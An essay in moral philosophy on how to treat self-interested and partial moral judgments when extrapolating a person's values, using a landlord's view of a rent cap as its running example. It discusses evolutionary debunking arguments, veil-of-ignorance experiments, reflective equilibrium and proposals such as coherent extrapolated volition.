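The best reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer is that their argument discredits too much. In *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), Guy Kahane points out that evolution explains our belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains partiality. An animal that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief, we also have to give up the belief that pain is bad. Impartiality would then be useless, because it requires us to care equally about everyone's good but doesn't specify what anyone's good is.

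Kahane adds that natural selection could hardly have favoured partiality on its own. An urge to put one's child first makes no difference to the child's survival unless the parent also has some idea of what is good for children, such as food and freedom from injury. So anyone who explains partiality by natural selection has already assumed that our beliefs about well-being evolved too.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that the badness of pain still seems true after careful reflection. But many people say the same of their special duties to their children. Kahane argues that if reflection alone could show these people to be wrong, we wouldn't need to bring in evolution. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could also answer that we directly experience how bad pain is, whereas we only believe that our children come first. Kahane replies that experiencing what pain is like isn't the same as perceiving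 an objective fact about its badness. Someone who thinks evolution explains our belief that pain is objectively bad can still accept that pain feels exactly as it does.

Crisp also thinks that favouring one's kin can survive this kind of argument. Sidgwick denied that we self-evidently owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally, and Crisp suspects that most rational people would disagree with Sidgwick. But Crisp has become more doubtful about self-interest. He imagines two outcomes that differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better, and he now finds it hard to see why it should matter that one of them is him. We could raise the same doubt about Marta's son, who might differ from an equally needy stranger only in being hers. Partialists and utilitarians disagree about how much this difference matters.

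Even a successful argument from evolution would give us little reason to discount Marta's partiality in an extrapolation. Kahane stresses that such arguments can remove our justification for a belief but cannot show that it is false. The justification they concern also depends on whether our beliefs track moral facts that are independent of us, whereas an extrapolation is meant to find what Marta would value after learning more. The evolutionary explanation should therefore be one of the things she learns. She might decide that it undermines her duty to her son, or she might keep her view, as most people would keep disliking pain after learning why they do.

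Evolution's influence on Marta also differs from that of her rents. The motorcycle experiments give us reason to think that she might see the cap differently if she had never bought the building. An evolutionary explanation of parental love applies to tenants as well as landlords, so it gives us no similar reason to think that her present view of her son hides an undistorted one.

### One thought too many

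Bernard Williams (1929–2003), an English philosopher and critic of utilitarianism, thought that demanding a justification can itself be a mistake. He discussed a man who can rescue only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man saves her both because she is his wife and because morality permits people to save their wives in such situations, he has "one thought too many", since she might have hoped he would save her just because she is his wife.

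This is a good objection to an extrapolation that lets Marta favour her son only if an impartial calculation approves. Such an extrapolation might reach the right conclusion for reasons she doesn't share. It would also stop letting her favour him as soon as the calculation came out against it, even though Marta herself would still favour him. But the example doesn't show how much partiality is acceptable. Saving your wife from drowning is very different from getting her a job that someone else is better qualified for.

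In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) accepts a good deal of partiality but wants an impartial reason for it. He follows R. M. Hare's later theory, which separates everyday moral thinking from a critical level at which we ask what habits and feelings it would be best for people to have. Parental love meets this standard, because children benefit from loving parents and because suppressing it would place a heavy burden on people. Some early kibbutzim, socialist collectives in Israel, raised all children together and disapproved of parents who showed special affection for their own, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to hold their sleeping children. Singer thinks such a policy would mainly produce guilt.

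He therefore thinks that Williams's objection doesn't apply to Hare's theory. A woman visiting a sick friend shouldn't be working out whether the visit maximises well-being, and the theory doesn't ask her to. But at other times, thoughtful people should examine their loyalties, and Singer says that philosophers who refuse to do so have "one thought too few". This is a reasonable reply, and value extrapolation consists largely of the kind of reflection he has in mind. But Marta's reflection needn't be utilitarian. She might examine her loyalty to her son and conclude that it needs no impartial reason.

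William Godwin argued in the 1790s that if Archbishop Fénelon and your mother were trapped in a burning building, you should save the archbishop, because his writings had brought happiness to thousands. The clergyman Samuel Parr objected that people's strongest passions are for those close to them and that morality shouldn't demand what they can't give. Singer reports that Godwin later allowed for love of one's parents and children. An accurate extrapolation of the younger Godwin's values would have had to predict this change. He became more partial after hearing objections, so we can't assume that reflection always makes people more impartial.

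The two approaches also set different limits. Singer allows only as much partiality as it takes to secure the benefits of family life and friendship. In his view, parents should meet their children's needs and more important wants and make them feel loved, but shouldn't satisfy every desire while others are in much greater need. This limit would allow a home for Marta's son but probably not a balcony. Broad's minimum implied something similar, although Broad took common sense to base the duty on the relationship itself.

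The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Special Obligations* notes that philosophers often use special duties to argue against consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes matters. If Marta has a special duty to her son because she is his mother, she has a reason to house him that other people don't have, even if someone else housing him would be equally good for everyone.

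The philosopher Niko Kolodny has tried to explain which relationships can support duties of this kind. He holds that the relationship itself gives a person reasons, so Marta's reason to help her son isn't just that she loves him or that he is especially deserving. But some relationships give no such reasons. Roughly, Kolodny thinks a relationship gives reasons for partiality when it is made up of encounters that each give reasons for a similar response. For example, a friend's help on one occasion gives us some reason for gratitude and concern, and a friendship contains many such occasions.

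Marta has looked after her son for most of his life, so on this view she clearly has reasons to be partial to him. A grown child whom she had given up at birth and never met would be a harder case. The view matters for extrapolation because it lets Marta consider what in her relationship with someone would justify favouring them, as well as how strongly she feels about them.

### Judging other people's families

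People also approve of partiality in families that aren't their own, which suggests that favouring family is more than a bias toward one's own relatives. Jamie Hughes (2017), in *In a Moral Dilemma, Choose the One You Love*, asked people to judge characters who had to choose between someone close to them and the greater good. Participants thought less of characters who acted impartially than of those who favoured the person close to them. They seem to have inferred that the impartial characters lacked empathy and compassion. But they were more forgiving of impartial characters who had a strong alternative justification.

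McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, found that participants gave a character more moral credit for helping a stranger than for helping a relative when the character didn't have to choose between them. But when the character did have to choose, participants thought worse of one who helped the stranger. This makes sense if people see helping family as a duty, because people get little credit for doing their duty and are blamed for neglecting it, even to do something generous.

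These judgments largely meet Rawls's condition, because nobody taking part stood to gain if a fictional character helped his cousin. So we can't explain them by a stake in the outcome. Nearly everybody has a family and benefits from a general expectation that relatives help each other, but that benefit is remote. The experiments show that many people hold family loyalty as a moral view about everyone. They don't show that the view is right, since a whole population can share a mistake.

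McManus and colleagues also found an exception for roles that require impartiality. Participants preferred a character in such a role who helped a stranger over one who helped a relative. Marta's case falls between the private and official ones. She owns the flat and may feel she can give it to anyone she likes. But if she has advertised it and taken applications from twelve people who think they have a fair chance, choosing her son looks more like an official's favouritism. An interviewer could describe both situations to her, with another landlord in her place, and ask which she would accept.

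### Nation, race and party

None of this shows that people may favour larger groups. "Everyone should put members of their own race first" contains no proper names, so it passes Firth's test as easily as the rule about parents. A racist might even grant other races the same right, as the English and Germans in Broad's example did for each other's nations. To distinguish family from race, we have to look at what supports each loyalty.

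Singer notes that people at various times have found favouring their race or religion as obviously right as favouring their family. Sidgwick described the morality of Victorian England as holding that we owe more to our parents, spouses, children, friends and neighbours, and perhaps to "our own race". Singer contrasts this with a more recent list by Alasdair MacIntyre, which includes family, city, tribe, clan and nation but not race. He suspects that MacIntyre left race out because of the crimes that racial loyalty has led to. If so, MacIntyre must have judged some inherited loyalties by a standard that didn't come from the loyalties themselves.

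Racial partiality clearly fails Singer's own standard. It has contributed to terrible crimes and done little good, and opposing it can work. He points out that white people in the American South now share bus seats with Black people without thinking about it, and that even most people who fought for segregation came to accept that they were wrong. Racial partiality also fails Kolodny's test, because Marta has no history with most people who share her skin colour that would call for special concern.

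This difference in stability helps predict what people would value on reflection. Parental partiality survived even in communities that tried hard to eliminate it, while racial partiality weakened considerably within a lifetime. But Southern whites changed their minds under pressure from protests, court orders and new laws as well as through reflection, so we can't be sure that arguments alone would have changed a segregationist's mind in 1955.

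Nations are a harder case. Citizens share laws, pay for each other's schools and hospitals, and may have to fight for each other, which might justify some special concern. Singer's argument about gratitude also supports this, because returning favours encourages cooperation, and fellow citizens cooperate a good deal. But most citizens never meet, and they don't need each other's love as a child needs its parents' love. Broad also observes that the group with the strongest claim on its members has varied. For the Greeks and Romans it was the city, in his own day it was usually the nation, and he thought it might one day be a class. This suggests that favouring the nation in particular owes a lot to history, even if people always need some larger group to belong to.

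National partiality can also lead to the deaths of outsiders. Singer gives the example of NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999. NATO only bombed from the air and lost nobody in combat, while about 300 Kosovar, 209 Serb and three Chinese civilians died. Even if a government has a special duty to protect its own soldiers, it doesn't follow that it may shift so much of the risk onto foreign civilians. When extrapolating the values of a person who supports such a policy, we would want to know whether she would accept it from another country that was bombing her own city.

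The difference between helping a group and judging in its favour is especially important with political parties. Someone who thinks her party has the best policies has a good reason to campaign for it, but not to excuse its lies while condemning the same lies from its opponents. In *Moral Tribalism*, Bocian, Cichocka and Wojciszke (2021) found that people's judgments of acts that served their own group's interests depended on collective narcissism, which is an exaggerated belief in the greatness of one's group combined with resentment when others don't recognise it. The benefit here went to the group rather than the person judging, unlike in Bocian and Wojciszke's earlier experiments on cheating.

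If such people differ from others who belong to the same group, membership alone is a poor reason for a discount. It would be better to look for a double standard. Suppose the landlords' association leaks a tenant leader's private letters to a newspaper, and Marta calls it a fair tactic. An interviewer could ask her, some weeks earlier or later, about a tenants' union that leaked a landlord's letters. If she calls that outrageous, one of her two judgments doesn't reflect what she thinks about leaking private letters, and we have good reason to suspect the one that favours her side. A parent who favours her son needn't have a double standard of this kind, because she can accept other parents favouring their own children.

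## Should a self-interested judgment be excluded, given less weight or corrected?

If someone extrapolating Marta's values suspects that her rents have influenced her view of the cap, he could exclude that view, as Rawls would, keep it but give it less weight, or estimate how far the rents have moved it and subtract that amount. He could also ask Marta again in a way that hides which side she is on. Or he could admit the view like any other judgment and let Marta decide, in the imagined reflection, how much her interest should count against it.

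### The same rating with different treatments

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose Marta rates the rent cap −6 on a scale from −10 (unjust) to +10 (just), while her other judgments, about fire doors, the neighbour's garden and rent caps in cities where she owns nothing, imply a rating of +2. Researchers estimate that being a landlord lowers such ratings by 4 points. For simplicity, the extrapolation averages her stated rating and the implied one.

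| Treatment of Marta's rating | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | (−6 + 2) / 2 | −2 |
| Half weight | (0.5 × −6 + 2) / 1.5 | about −0.67 |
| Estimated bias subtracted | (−2 + 2) / 2 | 0 |
| Excluded | +2 alone | +2 |

If the estimate of −4 is right for Marta, she would have rated the cap −2 without her rents, and the best average is 0. Equal weight and exclusion each miss this by 2 points, in opposite directions. Exclusion removes the bias, but also whatever Marta thinks about this cap that her other judgments don't reveal.

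Lowering the weight is a better remedy for unreliable judgments than for biased ones. It suits a judgment Marta made in a hurry, because that could be wrong in either direction. A weight of one third would also have produced 0 here, but only by coincidence. If her other judgments had also implied −6, the average would have stayed at −6 whatever the weight, but subtracting the bias from her stated rating would have moved the average to −4.

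Subtraction is only as accurate as the estimate of the bias, though. Suppose the shift varies between landlords with a standard deviation of 4, so that it lies between −8 and 0 for about two thirds of them. Statisticians usually advise weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance (the square of the standard deviation). If Marta's rating and the one implied by her other judgments each have an ordinary error with a standard deviation of 2, the implied rating has a variance of 4. The corrected rating has a variance of 4 + 16 = 20, so it gets a fifth as much weight as the implied rating, and the weighted average is (−2 + 5 × 2)/6, or about +1.33. The less we know about how far the rents moved Marta, the closer the average gets to the +2 that exclusion gives. So exclusion makes most sense when we have no useful estimate of the bias.

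These averages show only how strongly Marta's starting judgments favor each side. They don't predict what she would conclude on reflection, because people who reflect on two conflicting judgments often give one up instead of settling halfway between them. Asking her again with her role hidden would produce a new rating, which we can't calculate from these figures.

### Judgments against interest

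Suppose that a landlord will call the cap unjust with a probability of 0.95 if her underlying view (what she would think if she had no stake) condemns it, and 0.70 if it doesn't. When she calls it unjust, the odds that her underlying view condemns it rise by a factor of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, the likelihood ratio. If we thought there was a 50% chance that it did before she spoke, we should now think there is a 58% chance.

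For tenants, suppose the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.05. The ratio is 6, so hearing a tenant call the cap unjust raises our probability from 50% to 86%. His judgment is the same as Marta's, but it is much stronger evidence because tenants rarely say this unless they mean it.

The same figures also apply to a judgment that the cap is just. If everyone calls the cap either just or unjust, a landlord calls it just with a probability of 0.05 if her underlying view condemns it and 0.30 if it doesn't. Her calling it just is therefore evidence, by a ratio of 6, that her underlying view doesn't condemn it. The ratio for a tenant who calls it just is only 1.36.

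This is a problem for Rawls's condition, which covers losses as well as gains. Applied literally, it would exclude the judgment of the landlord who supports the cap as well as that of the one who opposes it, discarding the most informative judgment any landlord makes. Someone who wants to discount landlords' judgments because of their stake should discount only the self-favouring ones.

A verdict's value as evidence depends on how much the person's underlying view affects it, and a large stake is only a rough sign that the effect is small. A woman with a hundred flats has more to lose than Marta, but she might call the cap unjust with a probability of 0.90 if her underlying view condemns it and only 0.15 if it doesn't. Her verdict would then have a ratio of 6. A man who owns no property and repeats whatever his brother-in-law says might call it unjust with a probability of 0.60 either way,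 so we would learn nothing about his own view.

Excluding a judgment means treating its ratio as 1. Since 1.36 isn't far from 1, excluding one such verdict loses little evidence. But six independent verdicts with a ratio of 1.36 each together provide slightly more evidence than one with a ratio of 6, so a rule that excludes them all can lose a lot. Marta's verdicts on caps, deposits and evictions would provide less evidence than independent verdicts, because the same rents may be influencing all of them.

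These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. We would need to know the underlying views of many landlords, which is what we are trying to find out about Marta. The views landlords expressed before they bought property might be a reasonable substitute.

### Experiments with a veil of ignorance

It might be easier to get a judgment that self-interest hasn't influenced than to correct one that it has. Psychologists have tried to get such judgments by turning Rawls's veil of ignorance into an exercise.

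*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save five people. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people. They said what they would want from a purely selfish point of view, knowing that they would have a five in six chance of living if someone pushed the man and one in six otherwise. They then judged the ordinary dilemma, and approved of pushing more often than participants who had not done the exercise.

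The exercise had similar effects on judgments about a medical dilemma and a policy for self-driving cars, and Huang and colleagues report a similar effect on a real donation. Participants could give $200 to a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India or to one that would cure one person in America. Behind the veil, they had a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians, according to Marketplace's *want to be fair try ignorance* (2020). Those who did the exercise were more likely to choose the charity that would help people in India.

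The exercise also makes people calculate odds and imagine other people's positions, either of which might change their answers. To check this, the team ran a version with 735 participants about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some participants imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten people, which meant a one in ten chance of being the passenger. Others did the same kind of calculation with unfair odds, imagining a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. Those with fair odds were more likely to approve of saving the nine.

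Participants in most of these dilemmas had no personal stake, so the results show that the exercise changes moral judgments but not that it removes self-interest. In a later experiment closer to Marta's situation, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*) asked Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic about a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old had arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. In the first study, of 414 people, 66% of those who had done the veil exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of those who had not. In the second, of 1,256 people, the figures were 61% and 53%.

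Age made a large difference in the second study. Among participants over 60, only 33% of those who hadn't done the exercise accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 62% of those who had. Among those aged 18 to 30, the figures were 66% and 62%. So the gap between young and old disappeared, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the exercise completely eliminated the older participants' bias. But only 37 of the people over 60 had done the exercise, so their true acceptance rate could be from about 46% to 76%.

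The participants in these studies had to imagine that they didn't know who they were, but in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), some participants really didn't know their position. Its five studies recruited 2,508 people and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each person joined a group of four who harvested trees from separate fields, some much richer than others. (The other three players were bots, though participants in most of the studies thought they were human.) The participant then chose whether an AI assistant should help the players with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the richest ones. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose this principle, and others learned it only afterwards.

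People who didn't know their field chose to help the worst-off more often. In the first study, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times higher, but the analysis included only 209 people, so the plausible range is wide, from 2.7 to 37.6. The two largest studies found smaller odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the outcomes, and found no significant effect.

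### Did the choices last?

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most interesting participants are those who would now lose by repeating their choice. Among them, in the second study, 66% of the people who had chosen to help the worst-off without knowing their field kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Most people who had chosen to maximise the harvest abandoned that principle, including those who had chosen without knowing their field, of whom only 29% kept it. In the fourth and fifth studies, initially not knowing their field made no clear difference to whether people kept their choice.

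The more likely explanation for the gap between 66% and 30% is that self-interest had played less of a part in the choices made behind the veil, which is what an extrapolation needs. The gap doesn't show that the veil made anyone more steadfast. The people who had known their field had also known that helping the worst-off would help them, and many probably chose the principle for that reason and dropped it when the reason no longer applied. Still, a third of those who chose to help the worst-off behind the veil changed their minds once it would cost them, although the second round was hypothetical and they had no money to lose.

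The ventilator study also measured judgments after the veil was removed, since participants knew their age when they answered the ordinary question. But they answered it right after the exercise, and the first harvesting study took eleven minutes on average. We can't tell from such short sessions whether Marta would still hold her new view when the next rent was due.

### What the veil adds

A veil of ignorance might remove the influence of self-interest but introduce the influence of a person's attitude to risk. Suppose that with a rent cap everyone in the city would have a well-being of 5, and that without one, nine people in ten would have 7 and the tenth would have 1, for an average of 6.4. Behind the veil, a cautious person would choose the cap and a gambler would reject it, even if they agreed about what is just. Rawls expected people behind the veil to protect the worst-off, while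 Harsanyi expected them to maximise the average, so their dispute is partly about how much risk a reasonable person would take.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness matters much more than risk. In their first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, whereas mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51.2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants explained their choices after making them. Someone who has just chosen to help "the players who are most disadvantaged" will naturally call that fair, even if she was mainly worried about getting a bad field. One participant mentioned not knowing which field they would get and added, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". That could reflect a concern for fairness or a wish to protect themselves against getting a bad field.

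In the fourth study, the researchers told participants that the other players were bots. People behind the veil were still more likely to help the worst-off, though the effect was barely significant. Nobody owes a bot a fair share, so caution or habit must have played some part.

But some evidence suggests that people behind a veil of ignorance consider more than risk. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. If they had been thinking only about risk, their choices should have been the same in both cases.

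Attitudes to risk and views about justice may also be hard to separate. According to *Economics of the community mechanism*, Kameda and colleagues had people divide money among three others and also choose lotteries for themselves. People who favoured the worst-off when dividing money often preferred the lottery with the best worst outcome, although nobody had told them to imagine a veil of ignorance. Marta's caution didn't come from owning her building, and if it is part of how she thinks about other people's lives, it isn't biasing her judgment as her rents might be.

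The veil may also push people toward one kind of moral theory. The younger participants in the ventilator study hardly changed their answers. If self-interest had biased them toward the young, removing it should have lowered their support for the younger patient. Perhaps they weren't biased, or perhaps the exercise both removed bias and made everyone think in terms of years saved. Both effects would increase older people's support for the younger patient, but in young people the effects would cancel out. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

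Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics. That should worry anyone using the exercise to find out what a non-consequentialist values. If an experimenter asks Marta what she would selfishly want, given an equal chance of being anyone in the city, she has no reason to mention her objection about compensation. Her second answer, to the ordinary moral question, is therefore the one to use, but she gives it after several minutes of thinking about odds and payoffs, which may influence it.

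Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, treat a dominant judgment behind the veil as evidence in moral theory, assuming that the veil is "effective and robust". The failure with neutral labels is a reason to doubt its robustness. The results also depend on the options. In the footbridge dilemma somebody dies whatever happens, so a person who cares only about the worst outcome has no reason to prefer either option, and the choice depends on the number of survivors. In the harvesting game, people often accepted a smaller total to help the worst-off. So these experiments don't show whether people behind a veil are utilitarians.

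For Marta, it would be better to keep the question moral and hide only her role. An interviewer could describe a city where people will draw lots to decide who owns flats and who rents them, and ask whether a cap there would be just. She could still object that it takes property without compensation. But she would know that she is a landlord while answering. In the ventilator study, participants had to imagine an equal chance of being either patient, yet 83% of the young and only 62% of those over 60 then wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator. Older people may value the years after 65 more highly, but they may also have kept their own age in mind.

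### Marta is not the average landlord

The ventilator study also shows how an estimate that is accurate for a group can be wrong about its members. Without the exercise, 67% of participants over 60 thought it unacceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 38% with it. If the exercise never turned anyone against the younger patient, then 38 of every 67 older people who found this unacceptable would still have done so after the exercise. Correcting an older person's answer from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" would therefore be wrong more often than right.

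The same problem affects Marta's rating. The average shift of −4 could mean that half of all landlords shift by −8 and the other half don't shift at all. In that case Marta would rate the cap either −6 or +2 without the rents, and the corrected rating of −2 is wrong either way. Some landlords may even shift in the opposite direction. A man who is embarrassed about living off rents might rate the cap +3 instead of 0, and correcting his rating by the average would raise it to +7.

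An interviewer could get a better estimate of Marta's bias by asking her pairs of questions that are alike except that she has a stake in only one, such as whether a city may cap the rents of flats and whether it may cap the fees of car parks. Suppose that over four such pairs, she is on average 1 point harsher when she stands to lose. If one pair is about as reliable a guide to her bias as the average for landlords, the four pairs should get four times the weight of that average. The combined estimate is then (4 × −1 + 1 × −4)/5, or −1.6. Her corrected rating becomes −4.4, and averaging this with the +2 gives −1.2 instead of 0.

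However, such pairs reveal only bias that appears when Marta has something to lose. If twenty years of collecting rent have changed how she thinks about property in general, she will be just as harsh about car parks, and the gap will be zero. The +2 from her other judgments would be biased too. An interviewer would need evidence from before she bought the building to detect this, and even that wouldn't separate the effect of the rents from everything else that happened to her in that time.

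### Admitting everything

Rechnitzer and Schmidt would avoid these calculations at the start. They would include every judgment the person is at least somewhat committed to, and consider during the reflection whether it rests on self-interest. Marta would bring her view of the cap and the fact that it protects her income, and she would have to take both into account.

They argue against any prior selection for several reasons besides the danger of silencing people who have suffered an injustice. One is that people can't revise a judgment in reflection if it has already been excluded. If someone removes Marta's view of the cap beforehand, she never finds out what is wrong with it. Another is that several weak judgments can together outweigh a strong one, which can't happen if a filter has removed them one by one. They also suggest that people who begin by selecting the judgments they trust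 may be more reluctant to change them later. And they cite van Thiel and van Delden's point that reflection is partly creative and needs plenty of material.

They also ask what justifies the filter. On their view, a rule about which judgments to admit needs support from reflective equilibrium like any other claim, and the reflection that supports it can't already use the rule. So some reflection has to happen without a filter. They conclude that a filter adds nothing except the risk of losing something valuable, because people can consider the reasons for distrusting self-interested judgments as they reflect.

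In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight keeps Rawls's exclusion of partial judgments but drops the requirement of confidence. Suppose one principle matches ten of a person's judgments, each held weakly, while a rival matches only one, which she holds with complete confidence. If only confident judgments count, the rival wins, and Knight calls it bizarre to treat the other ten as though they didn't count at all. The same argument seems to apply to ten judgments that each favour her slightly. But one reason to treat the two kinds of judgment differently is that a person usually knows how unsure she is and can weigh her doubtful judgments accordingly, while Marta can't tell how much her rents have influenced her judgment.

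Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge the main argument for excluding such judgments at the outset. People with limited time have fewer judgments to examine if they discard the suspicious ones first. They are also less likely to be misled by a biased judgment and run out of time before they reach any defensible position. Rechnitzer and Schmidt leave open whether a filter is justified under serious time pressure, but think moral philosophy rarely faces such pressure. Value extrapolation is sometimes done under that kind of pressure. The daughter choosing her father's treatment may have only until the evening, and any extrapolation done in practice has to stop at some point.

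How much a biased starting point matters depends on how freely a person may revise her judgments. Knight describes Michael DePaul's distinction between conservative and radical versions of the method. In the conservative version, a person changes her judgments only to remove inconsistencies, and when judgments conflict, she gives up the ones she was initially less committed to. If an extrapolation works this way, the weight it gives to Marta's −6 largely determines the result, so a good discount matters a lot. In the radical version, she can change any judgment that reflection gives her reason to change, however strongly she first held it, so a biased starting point affects the result less.

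Under the radical version, though, Marta also has to notice her own bias. A warning probably won't be enough, but listing the weaknesses of her own case might help. Knight adds that people should seek out experiences that offset the ones that formed them, and gives the example of a white middle-class man watching a film about the lives of black working-class women. For Marta, this might mean spending a month renting a room from a landlord who doesn't answer the phone.

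Anyone who relies on such reflection and also applies a discount beforehand risks removing the same bias twice. If he corrects Marta's rating from −6 to −2, and she then moves another 4 points in the same direction after learning about landlords' biases, she ends up at +2.

Where resources allow, one could run the reflection twice, once with Marta's view of the cap and once without it. If both runs reach the same conclusion, it doesn't matter whether the view was self-interested. If not, one can go back to the first point where they diverge and see what her view was supporting. That may be a principle about compensation that she would defend on a tenant's behalf, or a claim that landlords can't afford repairs, which she could check against her own accounts.

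## What do proposals to extrapolate humanity's values do with selfishness?

Discounting a person's self-interested judgments requires first deciding which judgments are suspect. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known proposal for extrapolating everyone's values, skips this step. It starts with people as they are, including their greed and grudges, and relies on them to change their minds once they know more.

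Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. If we know this and hand him box A, we give him what he asked for but don't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew better his volition, and he wants a very advanced AI to act on the volition of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people who reflect alone miss what they would learn from each other.

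The AI would then act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled wish of 60%. Yudkowsky also thinks it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the extrapolation of a single person to three changes: the person knows more facts, considers more arguments, and has better self-understanding, perhaps with more self-control. The page also warns that this is far too difficult for the first very advanced AI.

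The AI never checks whether a person stands to gain from her own judgment. Marta's view of the rent cap goes into the extrapolation along with her wish for higher rents and her love for her son. If her rents have biased that view, the extra facts, arguments and self-knowledge have to correct the bias.

### Green shoes and grudges

Arbital gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and is convinced that his motives are kind. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind about the ban.

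In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he must because Steve hurts other people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and the reason he gives is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

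Such self-knowledge might work on Marta even if a warning about bias wouldn't, because she would find it hard to think she was immune after seeing a record of how her rents had changed her view of the cap. She would also learn how large her bias was, which someone correcting her rating from outside can only estimate.

But a printout like this changes only the minds of people who disapprove of what it reveals. The man with the green shoes thinks a ban needs a better reason than bitterness, and Fred thinks a killing needs a better reason than hatred. Suppose another landlord, Viktor, learns that he opposes the cap because of the money. He isn't surprised. He thinks everyone should look after himself, expects his tenants to do the same, and doesn't want to be different. His selfishness doesn't depend on a mistake about the world or about himself, so correcting his mistakes won't remove it. A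 new argument might persuade him, but there is no guarantee that it would.

Self-knowledge could still lead Viktor to stop calling the cap unjust and admit that he just doesn't want it. That would matter a lot if we were collecting moral judgments, because his objection would no longer be one. It matters less in CEV, which extrapolates everything people want, so his objection would still count as a preference.

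Extrapolating people toward who they wish they were doesn't reliably make them less selfish either. A landlord who regrets letting a tenant off a month's rent may wish he were tougher. Yudkowsky considers biasing the procedure against such results, for example by extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. He decides against it because the judgment that compassion is better than hatred comes from people, and will enter the extrapolation as part of their wish to be better. He doubts that most people lack this wish, but calls his intuition about it "worthless reasoning".

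Under Yudkowsky's procedure, it also matters whether Fred wants a particular desire to count toward his volition. So a person could choose her own discount, and Marta could ask the AI to ignore her interest in the rents. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a similar proposal in 2019. He suggested sorting a person's preferences into kinds, including those about the world, about who she is, and about her own preferences, and then combining them. A wish to be rich would count like any other wish about the world, but a wish to care less about money could lower its weight. Neither method would discount Viktor's selfishness, because he doesn't want it discounted.

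### Would selfishness survive reflection and great wealth?

How much of a problem Viktor is depends on how many people would be like him after reflecting and how much of the future they would want for themselves. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) examines an argument that selfish preferences would matter less as people got richer, even if nobody became a better person.

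The essay imagines a world in which advanced AI has made the people who decide society's direction millions of times richer than we are. Each extra dollar they spend on themselves does less for them than the last, but spending on others loses its value more slowly, or not at all. For example, suppose a woman's satisfaction is ln(s) + a/1,000,000, where s is what she spends on herself and a is what she spends on others. The next dollar for herself adds about 1/s, while the next dollar for others always adds one millionth. She therefore spends her first million on herself and everything beyond it on others. Although she cares very little about other people, she gives away half her money if she has two million dollars and 99.9% if she has a billion.

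The argument's weak point is its assumption that people run out of expensive things to want for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items, or want more and more shrines to herself. Suppose the woman in the example also likes shrines, and each dollar she spends on them adds two millionths to her satisfaction. She now spends half a million dollars on her comfort and the rest on shrines, and gives nothing to other people however rich she gets. So an extremely rich person would spend most of her money on whichever preference is hardest to satisfy, which could be a selfish one.

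They also look at how much rich people give away now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%, and they give away about $50 billion a year, about 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about extrapolated people, because today's billionaires haven't reflected for a thousand years and some may intend to give more later. But it shows that a person can be very rich and still find plenty of uses for her money.

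Reflection may not help much if people are free to ignore its results. Forethought's essay gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after years of ethical reflection, you could no longer justify caring more about your partner than about anyone else, and would spend the money differently. Most people with this suspicion would presumably still buy the present. The essay adds that people who remain self-interested might ask a superintelligent adviser only how to get more of what they already want.

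This worry applies less directly to CEV, because the AI acts on what people would want after reflecting, without waiting for them to agree. However, Yudkowsky wants people to have a say in how the AI extrapolates their values. If Viktor can refuse to let arguments for altruism influence his extrapolation, the AI again takes his present selfishness as given. If he can't refuse, somebody else has decided what kind of reflection counts as his.

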